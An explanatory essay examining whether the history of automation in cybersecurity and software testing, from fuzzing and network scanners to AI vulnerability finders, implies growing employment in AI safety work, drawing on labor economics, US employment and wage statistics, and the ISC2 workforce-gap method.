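# Cybersecurity and Software Testing as Precedents for AI Safety Labor: Automation and Employment

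## The two occupations, their tools and the argument drawn from them

Cybersecurity protects computer systems from people who try to break into them, and software testing checks programs for errors before and after release. Both fields have been automating parts of their work for decades, and some people now treat them as a guide to AI safety, a younger field of research, testing and engineering that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They argue that employers kept seeking more security workers as security tools got much better, so better AI safety tools should also leave that field needing more people. Whether this follows depends on which part of the work the tools took over, and on why demand for the rest grew.

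### What analysts and testers do

A security analyst's work is largely monitoring and maintenance. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* lists eight duties, beginning with monitoring an organization's networks for break-ins and investigating any that occur. Analysts also maintain firewalls and encryption software, study new methods of attack, write reports on attempted and successful breaches, and help colleagues who cannot get a new security product to work. They write and repeatedly test the plan for restoring the organization's systems after a disaster, and some are on call outside business hours. One of the eight duties is checking for vulnerabilities, the software flaws that an attacker can use.

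Testers spend far more of their time looking for flaws than analysts do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists a tester's duties as writing test plans for new software, running the tests by hand or with automated programs, and documenting bugs (flaws of any kind, dangerous or not). Testers also judge whether a program is awkward to use, and they repeat their checks after release and after every upgrade. The two occupations are close in size in the United States, with 192,900 analysts and 187,600 testers in 2025, but a machine that finds flaws cheaply applies to only a small part of the analyst's listed duties and to the central part of the tester's.

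### One flaw, from discovery to release

In an invented example, a company sells software that lets clinics receive scanned documents from patients. Each file begins with a number giving its length, which the program uses without checking. Anyone who sends a file with a false length can make the program write past the end of the memory it set aside, and a skilled attacker can use this overflow to run commands on the clinic's server.

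*Finding* the flaw means noticing that such a file breaks the program. A tester might try one by hand, a tool might come across one, or an outside researcher might send one in.

The next stage is *triage*, which means deciding which reports are real, how serious they are and who must act. Someone repeats the crash to rule out a false positive, a report of a problem that doesn't exist. Then they work out whether an attacker could do more than crash the program, which versions have the flaw, and which team owns the code.

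In *patching*, a developer changes the software to remove the flaw. Here the patch might be two lines that compare the stated length with the real one. Testers rerun the existing tests, since a patch can break something else, and add the malicious file to the collection so that they will notice if a later version brings the flaw back.

At *release*, the clinics receive the patch and a notice of what it repairs. An analyst at each clinic has to install it, and may have to search old logs for signs that an attacker got in before the patch. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes the benefit to defenders as permanent, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is patched. This is true only of copies that somebody has updated.

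People in several occupations spend time on a single flaw, and the person who writes the patch is usually neither an analyst nor a tester. Saving some of that time therefore does not necessarily reduce jobs in the occupation where one would expect the losses.

### The tools

For most of their history, the tools have dealt with the first of these stages. The table gives one early or well-known example of each kind.

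| Year | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Lint, from Bell Labs: static analysis | Reads source code without running it and flags suspicious patterns |
| 1990 | Fuzzing, from Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin | Runs a program on very many generated inputs and records those that make it fail |
| 1995 | SATAN, an early network scanner | Checks the machines on a network against a list of known weaknesses |
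| 2011 | EvoSuite: test generation | Writes test cases for programs in the language Java |
| 2026 | Mythos, a language model from the AI company Anthropic | Finds vulnerabilities and can write the attacks that use them |

The last row covers more stages of the work than the others. A fuzzer produces a crashing input, which a person then has to interpret. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* describes AI agents that repeatedly try attacks against a working copy of the system until they have weeded out the false positives and confirmed the fixes, which covers triage and part of patching. The same site's essay on instant software had rated AI systems as poor at writing patches, so their coverage of the later stages was uneven when the two essays appeared.

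### Three effects on the demand for labor

Economists have studied in general terms how tools affect employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, each done by either people or capital, which includes software as well as machinery. They order the tasks from N − 1 to N by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do those above it. Automation raises I, and the invention of new tasks that suit people raises N. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of income is N − I.

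Their measure of the demand for labor is the wage bill, everything employers pay their workers:

Wage bill = value added × labor share

Automation affects the demand for labor in two ways. The *displacement effect* is the loss of labor demand when a machine takes over a task, and it always lowers the labor share. The *productivity effect* is the rise in demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken over, which happens because cheaper production raises output. New tasks have a third effect, the *reinstatement effect*, which is the gain in labor demand when work arises that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo give computer security as an example of such work, which computers themselves created.

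In the model, the gains need not outweigh the losses. The technologies most dangerous to employment are what they call "so-so technologies", which do a task barely better or more cheaply than the workers they replace. One of their examples is automated customer service, which displaces staff but saves little. Where labor is scarce and wages are high, the same substitution saves a lot, and automation tends to raise the demand for labor. Security looks like the second case, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports median pay of $129,180 for analysts in May 2025. The median for testers was lower, at $104,300, but still about twice the median for all US workers.

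Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement cut US labor demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement added 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement cut it by 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement added only 0.35 percent. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which lists AI oversight and human verification among the new tasks that AI creates, credits Acemoglu and Restrepo with showing that new tasks have roughly offset displacement, but their estimates show this only for the first period. Acemoglu and Restrepo also infer these estimates for whole industries, from changes in the labor share that wages and capital costs cannot explain, so the estimates cannot show what happened to any one occupation.

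According to a footnote in the same paper, some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines better than people from the start. This matters for AI safety because it means a technology can create a great deal of new work but very little new employment.

### A worked example: 100 hours per flaw

Suppose a flaw takes 60 hours of labor to find and 40 to triage and fix, for a total of 100. A new tool that cut the finding time by 90 percent, to 6 hours, would reduce the total to 46.

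A group that handles 1,000 flaws a year used to need 100,000 hours, or 50 people at 2,000 hours each. The tool cuts the time per flaw from 100 hours to 46, so the group now needs 23 people. Without new tasks, all 50 keep their jobs only if the number of flaws rises to about 2,170 a year. If it only doubles, the group needs 46 people, 8 percent fewer than before. New tasks can make up the difference. With 1,500 flaws, the old work takes 69,000 hours, and the group stays at 50 people if it finds another 31,000 hours of useful work, such as training developers or checking the tool.

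Even where employment holds steady, the share of hours spent finding flaws falls from 60 percent to 13 percent, and the hours spent on triage and fixing more than double.

The threshold of 2.2 assumes that the tool speeds up only the first stage, finding flaws. A tool that found flaws with no human time would still leave 40 hours of triage and fixing, and would raise the threshold only to 2.5. If the tool in the 2.2 case also halved the time for triage and fixing, 26 hours would remain and the number of flaws would have to rise almost fourfold. If it cut every stage by 90 percent, the number would have to rise tenfold. A tool that reports many false positives lowers the threshold, because somebody has to read and dismiss them, which adds to the 40 hours.

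More generally, let h be the hours per flaw, and suppose the price of handling a flaw falls in proportion to h. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If e is constant, total hours are proportional to h^(1 − e), so employment doesn't change when e is 1. In the example, an elasticity of 0.5 cuts total hours by about a third, and an elasticity of 1.5 raises them by nearly half.

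People who expect tools to create security jobs are assuming, usually without saying so, an elasticity above 1. Help Net Security's *Will AI kill cybersecurity jobs?* more or less states this assumption by citing the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The article also cites bank tellers as a precedent. Cash machines cut the typical branch from 20 employees to 13, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 percent more of them between 1988 and 2004. By the same arithmetic as for the flaws, banks needed 54 percent more branches to keep employment level with 13 people per branch. A 43 percent increase would have left employment about 7 percent lower, so if the number of bank employees grew, as the article reports, something besides cheaper branches was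 adding jobs.

### The argument and its premises

With these pieces in place, the argument from security to AI safety can run as follows.

1. Tools for finding software flaws improved greatly over several decades.
2. The work of securing software grew over the same decades, and so did the number of people doing it.
3. The work grew because opponents kept changing their methods and software kept changing too.
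4. AI safety work has the same two features.
5. Therefore the AI safety workforce will also grow as its tools improve.

The table above is enough evidence for the first premise. The second premise makes one claim about the amount of work and another about the number of workers, and one can be true without the other. The group with twice the flaws and 46 people showed that more work can be done with fewer workers.

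Three sources support the third premise. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) describes attackers who research ways around each new defense, and adds that an AI system guarding a network is itself another target. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to grow because attacks have become more frequent and because AI and online commerce need protection. The Star's *One job that is growing in the AI era* (2026) reports that hiring has surged as workers use AI to write code and sometimes introduce vulnerabilities. "We're going to need people to deal with the bug-pocalypse," LinkedIn's security chief, Lea Kissner, told the paper. These causes are plausible, but none of the sources measures how much of the growth each one accounts for.

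The third premise also differs from the Jevons story, though people often confuse the two. In the Jevons story, the tools cause the growth by making security cheap enough that people buy more of it. The third premise attributes the growth to attackers and new software, so it would have happened with or without better tools. If that is right, the tools may have held employment below what it would otherwise have been, and tools and jobs would still have risen together. Software testing offers a partial check, because testers also face constantly changing software but have no opponent who studies their methods, and employment in the two fields has recently moved in opposite directions.

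On the fourth premise, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes attacks that Microsoft's specialists staged on AI systems to find their weaknesses, argues that technical advances alone cannot "solve" AI safety. It expects repeated rounds of breaking and fixing, and says the work "will never be complete". *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) recommends that researchers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, copy security's habit of continual updating against evolving threats. Both papers support the comparison between the fields, but neither argues that the work will occupy more people. Work that never ends could still occupy a fixed number of people, or a shrinking number who supervise machines. The conclusion follows from the fourth premise only if one of the labor effects applies, and if an elasticity or a supply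 of new human tasks makes that effect large enough.

Other writers draw different lessons. Todd (2025), in *How not to lose your job to AI*, accepts that cash machines raised the employment of bank clerks but says this lasted only until online banking automated much more of the job. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that AI agents devised a method for reducing deception in a model, and that the method outperformed the ideas of experienced researchers. This suggests that machines may take the new tasks as well as the old. The post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that some safety work, potentially most of it, will have to be automated. Schneier on Security predicts that the new tools will eventually favor defenders, at least for systems that are easy to patch. A lasting advantage of that kind would weaken the pressure from opponents that the third premise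 depends on. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, found in 23 interviews in late 2025 that organizations expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who can choose research directions and judge what AI systems produce.

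## How many people do this work, and whether there is a shortage

The United States had about 10,000 more security analysts in 2025 than in 2024, and about 14,000 fewer testers. Employment growth is different from a shortage of workers, though people often confuse the two. The argument from security to AI safety relies on employment growth in security. A lasting shortage of security workers would strengthen the argument by suggesting that better tools never came close to meeting the demand for security work.

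### The official counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has two sets of employment figures for these occupations. Its annual survey of employers leaves out the self-employed, while the figures behind its ten-year projections include them. Part of any rise from a survey figure to a projections figure may therefore come from counting the self-employed.

| Date | Analysts | Testers | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
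| May 2021 | – | 190,120 | Employer survey |
| May 2022 | 163,690 | – | Employer survey |
| May 2023 | 175,350 | – | Employer survey |
| 2024 | about 182,800 | 201,700 | Projections |
| 2025 | 192,900 | 187,600 | Projections |

The 2021 count of testers is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021*, and the 2024 count is from the projections, as republished in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The 2024 figure for analysts, about 182,800, is implied by the Bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), which projects growth of 28.5 percent, or 52,100 jobs.

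Figures within each series can be fairly compared. The number of analysts grew by 7.1 percent between May 2022 and May 2023 in the employer survey, and by 5.5 percent between 2024 and 2025 in the projections series. The number of testers fell by 7.0 percent between 2024 and 2025. The tester counts of 190,120 and 201,700 cover different groups of workers, so the 6 percent difference between them should not be read as growth.

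Sampling error probably does not explain the changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a relative standard error of 1.7 percent for its 2021 count of testers, and of 1.3 percent and 1.1 percent for its 2022 and 2023 counts of analysts. If the 2024 and 2025 counts are about as accurate and their errors are independent, the change between them has a standard error of about 2.4 percent for testers and 1.7 percent for analysts. Both changes are then roughly three standard errors from zero.

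A change of job category is harder to rule out. All the tester figures use the same occupational code, 15-1253, so the fall does not come from comparing two different published categories. But employers choose job titles, and a company that asks its testers to write code and then retitles them as developers would lower one count and raise the other without anyone leaving. Over the same year, the number of software developers rose to 1,717,800, an increase of about 23,000, which is larger than the fall in testers. These totals cannot distinguish retitling from layoffs. They also stop in 2025, before the flaw-finding models of 2026.

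The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), written under contract by the research institute RTI International, put the US cybersecurity workforce at between 164,000 and 3,492,000 people, depending on the definition. The low figure counts only security analysts, while the high figure counts everyone in the nine occupations that the report links to security, many of whom may do little security work. This 21-fold difference is a reason to distrust any claim about the security workforce made without defining who is included.

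### What the projections assume

On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected slower growth for both occupations than it had a year earlier.

| Occupation | 2024–34 projection | 2025–35 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 182,800 to 234,900 (+28.5%) | 192,900 to 233,400 (+21%) |
| Testers | 201,700 to 221,900 (+10%) | 187,600 to 198,200 (+6%) |

The two cuts look similar in percentages, but the projected end point for analysts hardly changed, while the one for testers fell by 23,700 jobs. Growth for analysts looks slower mostly because the occupation had already made some of the expected gain by 2025. Measured from the 2024 base, the new end point would still be a rise of about 28 percent. For testers, even the projected rise of 6 percent would leave the country with fewer of them in 2035 than it had in 2024.

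Neither projection is good evidence about what AI will do to these jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. According to a technical note, the method is "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress becomes much faster. The Bureau considered letting AI raise productivity more in some industries than in others, but it has no data for estimating the differences. If productivity rose equally everywhere, projected output would rise but the projected number of jobs would stay the same, because the method assumes full employment in the final year.

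The Bureau supports this caution by arguing that technology has tended to change occupations gradually, since each job combines many tasks and employers need time to reorganize them. It also recommends relying on the direction and relative size of projected changes rather than the exact values. Read this way, the projections support only the claim that analysts will do better than testers if the next decade resembles earlier ones. Citing the 21 percent figure as evidence that AI will leave security jobs intact is largely circular, because the projection already assumes gradual change.

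The projections cannot reveal a shortage either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics links labor supply and labor demand in its model, so it projects no overall shortage or surplus. Its figures for job openings don't measure a shortage, because an occupation can have thousands of openings a year just from replacing workers who leave. The Bureau expects about 14,100 openings a year for analysts, of which only about 4,100 come from growth. Most of the rest arise when analysts change occupation or retire. For testers, the earlier edition projected 14,000 openings a year, with only about 2,000 from growth.

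### How the workforce gap is put together

The shortage figure people usually quote comes from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. Its *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) put the world's workforce gap at 4,763,963 people, 19.1 percent more than in 2023. Over the same year, its estimate of the workforce rose 0.1 percent, to 5,468,173.

ISC2 defines the gap with this formula:

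Workforce gap = (workers wanted over the next 12 months − current workers) − (workers entering the field − workers leaving it)

In a hypothetical country, organizations want 1,000 security workers and have 700. If 100 people will enter the field in the coming year and 40 will leave, the gap is the current shortfall of 300 minus the net gain of 60, or 240.

ISC2 first estimates the size of the US security workforce. It asks people how many security workers their organizations employ, scales the answers up using government counts of businesses of each size, and combines the result with other organizations' estimates and trends from earlier years. It then uses the US estimate as a baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable figures of their own. The survey for the 2024 edition had 15,852 respondents, 46 percent of them in the United States.

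Two features of the method largely explain the 2024 result. One is that ISC2 includes China and India in the gap but leaves them out of the workforce estimate, because it lacks reliable data. In the country tables of ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024), China's gap grew by about 327,000 and India's by about 284,000, which together make up 80 percent of the worldwide increase. Without them, the gap grew by about 10 percent, to 1.64 million. Yet only 7 percent of the respondents, around 1,100 people, were in the two countries.

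The same mismatch distorts a popular comparison between the existing workforce and the number of workers needed. ISC2 puts the need at 10.2 million by adding the gap to the workforce, but the gap includes missing workers in China and India, whose existing workers are not in the workforce figure. As a result, the world appears to have barely half the security staff it needs. With both countries excluded from both figures, the existing workforce is 77 percent of the stated need.

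ISC2 also counts a need whether or not anyone will pay for it. According to its appendix, hiring freezes and layoffs do not reduce the gap, because an organization still needs the same workers even when it cannot afford to hire them. In 2024, lack of budget replaced lack of talent as the most common explanation for staff shortages. That year, 37 percent of respondents reported budget cuts and 25 percent reported layoffs in their security teams.

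Under these rules, cutbacks can widen the gap. If a company says it needs ten security workers and lays off one of its eight, its gap rises from two to three. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States, where ISC2 estimated that the workforce fell by 39,703 while the gap rose by 21,322. The number of workers that US organizations said they needed, calculated by adding the workforce and the gap as ISC2 does for the world, fell by 1 percent. A growing gap therefore cannot show that better tools failed to satisfy the demand for labor.

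ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) gives no estimate of the workforce gap, explaining that respondents in 2024 and 2025 had put the need for critical skills ahead of the need for more people. The explanation is reasonable, but it applied equally to 2024, when ISC2 did publish an estimate. In that year, 64 percent of respondents already thought that missing skills could do more harm than missing staff.

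Respondents to ISC2's 2025 survey still reported staff shortages. 34 percent said their teams had the right number of people, up from 30 percent, and another 4 percent said they had too many. But 59 percent reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 percent. Both sets of answers call for some caution, because ISC2 certifies people in these skills and most of those it surveys work in the field.

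### The case against a shortage

Sceptics distinguish between wanting a worker and having a funded vacancy. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics report compares industry claims of 480,000 to 570,000 unfilled US positions in 2023 with its own searches of job sites, which found 14,000 to 55,000 open cybersecurity postings. A wider search for any job that called for data security skills found more than 100,000.

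Part of the difference may come from the period each count covers. CyberSeek, a jobs database, counts advertisements over twelve months to reach its figure of 570,000. If the average advertisement stays up for one month, about 47,500 are up at any one time, which is within the range found in the searches. ISC2's figure of 480,000 can't be reconciled this way because it isn't a count of advertisements.

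The searches do not prove that employers have no jobs to fill. One advertisement may cover several jobs, some employers recruit privately, and 62 percent of hiring managers in the 2024 ISC2 survey had open roles on their teams. But the same ISC2 publication cites LinkedIn data showing that new US cybersecurity postings fell by 5.4 percent in the same year that the US workforce gap rose by 4.4 percent.

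Pay is a second and better test of whether there is a shortage. In *Hackers Wanted*, a study for the research organization RAND, Libicki, Senty and Pollak (2014) describe how demand for security workers jumped after 2007, the year of large cyberattacks on Estonia. Training takes years, so higher pay could bring in few new workers at first, and employers competing for the existing ones drove pay up sharply. Over a longer period, the high pay should attract newcomers and pay should rise more slowly, though it would probably stay above its 2007 level. They expected the difficulty in hiring to largely resolve itself, and warned that a rush to train people could produce too many specialists with narrow skills.

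On this account, a shortage is relative to a particular wage. The full RAND report rephrases the "manpower shortage" as a rising difficulty in finding and keeping qualified people "at what are considered reasonable wages". If employers want many more workers than they can find and have the money to hire them, they should offer higher wages, and pay in that occupation should rise faster than pay elsewhere.

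How much pay should rise relative to other jobs depends on how workers and employers respond to it. The rise needed to close a shortfall is roughly g / (s + d), where g is the shortfall as a share of the workforce, s is the percentage by which the supply of workers rises when pay rises by 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which the number employers want to hire falls. In 2024, ISC2's estimate of the US gap was 39 percent of its estimate of the US workforce. If s were 1 and d were 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, closing that gap would take a pay rise of 26 percent. If slow training held s down to 0.2, the rise would have to be 55 percent. Either rise would come on top of ordinary wage growth.

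### What happened to pay

The wage data don't show a shortage on that scale. By one secondary calculation, analysts' pay grew 29.5 percent between 2019 and 2025, while pay in the median occupation grew 24.5 percent. Analysts' median pay was $129,180 in 2025, which implies a 2019 median of about $99,750. If their pay had grown only as fast as the median occupation's, it would have reached about $124,200 in 2025. After six years of reported shortage, they therefore earned 4 percent, or about $5,000 a year, more than they would have at that slower rate.

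Bureau of Labor Statistics tables give more detail on the later part of the period. In the table below, a tenth of workers earned less than the low figure and a tenth earned more than the high one.

| Occupation and date | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, May 2022 | $66,010 | $112,000 | $174,540 |
| Analysts, May 2023 | $69,210 | $120,360 | $182,370 |
| Analysts, May 2025 | $75,090 | $129,180 | $199,850 |
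| Testers, May 2021 | $48,960 | $98,220 | $153,250 |
| Testers, May 2025 | $61,440 | $104,300 | $167,010 |

Median pay for analysts rose by 15.3 percent in the three years to May 2025. It rose by 7.5 percent in the first year, then by about 3.6 percent a year over the next two. Libicki and colleagues expected roughly this pattern once newcomers arrived, and newcomers did arrive. The number of US degrees and certificates awarded each year in computer security rose by 271 percent between 2012 and 2022, to about 25,000, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics report.

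Analysts' pay rose faster than that of testers, whose median pay rose by only 6.2 percent over four years, as one would expect in a strong market for security workers. But sceptics argue that if the field were really trying to hire two-fifths more people, analysts' pay growth should have exceeded the median occupation's by more than a few percentage points. In 2025, a fifth of the security professionals ISC2 surveyed also said they had received no raise in the past year.

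The wage test also has weaknesses. A median covers everyone in the occupation, including people who have been in the same job for years, so it may lag behind what employers offer new recruits. It also depends on the mix of workers, so if employers hired many beginners at low salaries, the median could stay flat even as every existing worker's pay rose. And if the shortage affects only a few kinds of expert, the median will barely change.

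### Slow training and missing skills

People who believe there is a shortage reply that security workers take years to train and that those available often have the wrong skills, so employers can be short of staff even when average pay grows slowly. The slow training does little to support their case. In RAND's analysis, it makes pay rise sharply after demand increases, because competing employers bid for a fixed number of people. For pay to grow slowly during such a shortage, something must be stopping employers from bidding.

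There are a few possible explanations. Government agencies have fixed pay bands, which RAND thought were most likely to limit pay for the best-qualified staff. Large organizations can train their own people instead of hiring, and RAND found several doing so, while smaller ones feared that anyone they trained would leave. Security managers may also know whom they need but lack the authority to spend the money. In 2025 a third of respondents said their organizations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately. That is a problem for those organizations, and perhaps for their customers, but what they lack is money for security, and training more analysts would not fix that.

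Skill mismatch is the stronger part of the reply. Having many applicants doesn't help an employer who needs someone to secure AI systems if none of them can do it. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 41 percent of respondents named AI as a skill their teams needed and 36 percent named cloud security. Asked why they were missing skills, 30 percent said they could not find the people and 29 percent said they lacked the budget to hire enough of them, so respondents cited scarcity and money about equally often. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics report similarly suggests that the country may have enough new workers, and that the gap comes from unclear routes into the profession and poor information about the skills it requires. It also describes unemployment among security workers as low, which is consistent with most experienced people already having jobs.

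If the shortage is a mismatch, pay for the scarce experts should rise faster than pay for everyone else, which the wage tables can partly test. RAND placed the shortage mainly among the top 1 to 5 percent of the workforce, people able to detect the most capable intruders or find hidden vulnerabilities, who could often earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year in 2014. Between May 2022 and May 2025, analysts' pay at the 90th percentile rose by 14.5 percent, slightly less than the median. Since May 2023 it has risen by 9.6 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for the median. Only the second comparison fits a mismatch, and neither measures the pay of the experts RAND described, because the tables report nothing above the 90th percentile. RAND's evidence was also thin, since it came from interviews with 14 organizations and experts, five of them government bodies.

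The most defensible reading is that US employers have had trouble hiring certain specialists but have not had hundreds of thousands of paid security jobs they could not fill. Analysts' jobs have still grown, so the argument from security to AI safety can still rest on the employment evidence, but not on the workforce gap. The shortage of specialists also complicates the argument, because one of the scarce skills in RAND's account was finding hidden vulnerabilities, a task the newest tools perform.

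### Whether testers are in short supply

The official figures for testers include no estimate comparable to ISC2's gap, but they suggest that there is no general shortage. Employment fell by 7 percent in a year, and median pay rose by about 1.5 percent a year between 2021 and 2025, less than half the recent rate for analysts. If employers had been struggling to find testers, pay would probably have risen faster as the number of testers fell. A drop in both employment and relative pay looks more like weaker demand, although the retitling of testers as developers could produce some of the same pattern if the better-paid testers changed titles first.

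The exception in the wage table is the low figure for testers, which rose by 25.5 percent, four times as fast as the median. Employers may have had to pay more for basic testing, or they may have stopped buying it, removing the lowest-paid jobs from the count. The wage data fit either explanation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects strong demand for testers as more products depend on software, even though it projects fewer testers in 2035 than in 2024.

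## The view that better tools create more security work

Analysts' jobs have grown while security tools improved, and one explanation is that the tools create work. Suppose a company has 300 servers running outdated software but no list of them, so nobody is dealing with them. A network scanner produces the list in an afternoon. This saves staff the search, but somebody must then decide which servers matter most, persuade their owners to update them, and justify to an auditor the ones left alone.

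In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, this is a claim about the reinstatement effect, the gain in labor demand from new tasks. It holds only if people spend more time resolving the problems a tool reveals than the tool saves them in searching, and if organizations feel bound to resolve the problems they know about. Unlike the Jevons story, it doesn't require customers to buy more security when the price falls. Kilian and Ingram, who work on software security at Google, write in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that finding more vulnerabilities adds to the burden on maintainers of open-source software, because maintainers have to keep the tests running and write the fixes.

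### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing is a good test of this view because it thoroughly automates the search for flaws. A modern fuzzer could find the false-length flaw in the clinics' document software in six steps.

1. *Seed inputs.* Someone gives the fuzzer a few ordinary files, such as ten scanned documents that the program opens without trouble.
2. *Mutation.* The fuzzer copies a seed and alters it at random. It might flip a bit, delete a block, or put a huge number where a small one stood. Then it runs the program on the altered file.
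3. *Coverage feedback.* Counters added to the program record which parts of the code each file causes to run. If an altered file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as another seed.
4. *Crash.* Eventually an altered file has a false length, and the program writes where it should not. Extra checks known as sanitizers stop the program at that moment. Without them it might carry on and fail later, somewhere unrelated.
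5. *Removal of duplicates.* Thousands of files may trigger the same flaw, so the fuzzer groups the crashes by where in the code the program stopped, and keeps an example from each group.
6. *Reproducible report.* The fuzzer trims the file to the smallest version that still causes the crash. It stores this with the program's version and a list of the functions that were running, so a developer can repeat the crash at will.

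Coverage feedback greatly speeds up the search. Suppose the program rejects any file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte marker. Guessing all four bytes at once takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. If the program checks the marker one byte at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, and the fuzzer keeps the file that reached it. It then needs about 256 tries for each byte, or 1,024 in all.

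People do work at three main points in the process. The first is writing the harness, a short program that connects the fuzzer to the software. A fuzzer produces raw bytes, but much software consists of libraries, collections of functions for other programs to use, which have no obvious place to put those bytes. The harness converts the bytes into the inputs the functions expect and calls the functions in the right order. Its author has to know which functions receive data from untrusted sources. A harness that skips a required setup step will cause crashes that no real user could cause, and someone then has to identify them as false positives.

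After a crash, someone has to judge how serious it is. The crash report shows where the program stopped, but it may not show whether an attacker could use the flaw to read patients' records or only to make the program restart. Then a developer has to write the patch. According to *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026), a review of people's role in fuzzing, much of the human effort goes into repetitive work such as removing duplicate seeds, adjusting the fuzzer's scheduling and filtering false positives out of crash reports.

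### From 88 utilities to 1,000 projects

The original fuzzer had no seeds and no coverage feedback. One of its inventors was working from home over a telephone line on a stormy night when noise on the line inserted stray characters into his commands. To his surprise, they crashed standard programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed this up in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, published in 1990, by feeding random characters to 88 utility programs across seven versions of Unix. Programs that did not need a live user received twelve kinds of input, which varied in length from 1,000 to 100,000 characters and in the types of character included.

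The researchers counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct. Even so, between 24.5 and 33.3 percent of the utilities failed on each of the six versions they tested broadly. In total, 118 of the 420 combinations of program and system failed, or 28 percent. IBM's version had been through commercial product testing, and 24.5 percent of its utilities still failed.

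Scripts ran the tests and saved the inputs that caused crashes. People did nearly everything after that. They traced crashes back to the source code and sorted them by cause, such as failing to check the bounds of an array or ignoring an error code. After studying a random string that had crashed the command shell, the program that reads a user's typed instructions, they wrote a second string that made most versions of the shell hang. They also produced a list of bug reports and fixes. *Fuzz Revisited*, a 1995 repeat of the tests by Miller, Koski and colleagues, found that every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, though failure rates were still significant.

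This early history fits the view well. A simple generator of random characters exposed a long list of bugs, and only people could fix them.

Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service launched in December 2016, runs modern fuzzing continuously on open-source software. After five months, Google (2017) reported over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

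Handling the bugs in those totals would take relatively few full-time workers. At the 40 hours of triage and fixing per flaw assumed in the opening section's worked example, 50,000 bugs would take 2 million hours, or 1,000 years of work for one person. Spread over the eight and a half years to May 2025, that is about 120 full-time jobs. The 40 hours is an invented figure, but even five times as many hours per flaw would mean about 600 jobs, many of them for developers rather than security analysts. Companies also run fuzzers on their own private code, which these totals leave out. Still, OSS-Fuzz is much better evidence that tools create tasks than that they explain the growth of an occupation with 192,900 members.

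Google has also been automating the tasks that fuzzing created. In 2023, about seven years after the launch, it showed that language models could write and improve harnesses. SC Media, a security news site, reported that further work on the system extended fuzzing to more than 370,000 new lines of code in 272 projects. It also uncovered 26 bugs that Google said it could not have found without the new harnesses. That is few compared with the earlier 50,000 bugs, so by then the model-written harnesses had saved more labor than they had created.

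Later research suggests that models can do a large part of this work. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) compared three systems for writing harnesses and found that showing the model examples of how other code uses a function helped most consistently. The researchers then tested an improved method on 243 functions from OSS-Fuzz projects. Over 78 percent of the resulting harnesses made the fuzzer run more of the target function's code within an hour, though running more code is only a step toward finding flaws.

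In July 2026, Google extended the automation to patching. Kilian and Ingram describe a pipeline that passes each vulnerability to CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for the root cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input and still passes its other tests. It handles only memory errors in C and C++ programs. Google's engineers review each proposed patch, but Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure for the trial phase.

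The history of fuzzing supports the claim that tools create new tasks for people, but not the claim that people keep those tasks. Writing harnesses was skilled work for some years, and then models began to do it. The work still left to people includes deciding whether to accept a machine's patch and finding the flaws that fuzzers miss. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz for years can still contain serious vulnerabilities, and explains how to look for them.

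### What scanners miss

Scanners leave people with a different kind of work, which is discovering new flaws. The simplest network scanner identifies the programs and versions running on each machine and looks them up in a list of known flaws. It can report only flaws that somebody has already discovered and added to the list.

*Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) describes the three parts of a web scanner. A crawler follows links to find every page and input field. An attack module then fills those fields with text likely to expose a known type of flaw, and an analysis module checks the replies for signs of success. For example, the scanner might type a quotation mark into a login form. If the site replies with a database error, it is probably passing visitors' text straight to its database, which would let an attacker insert commands.

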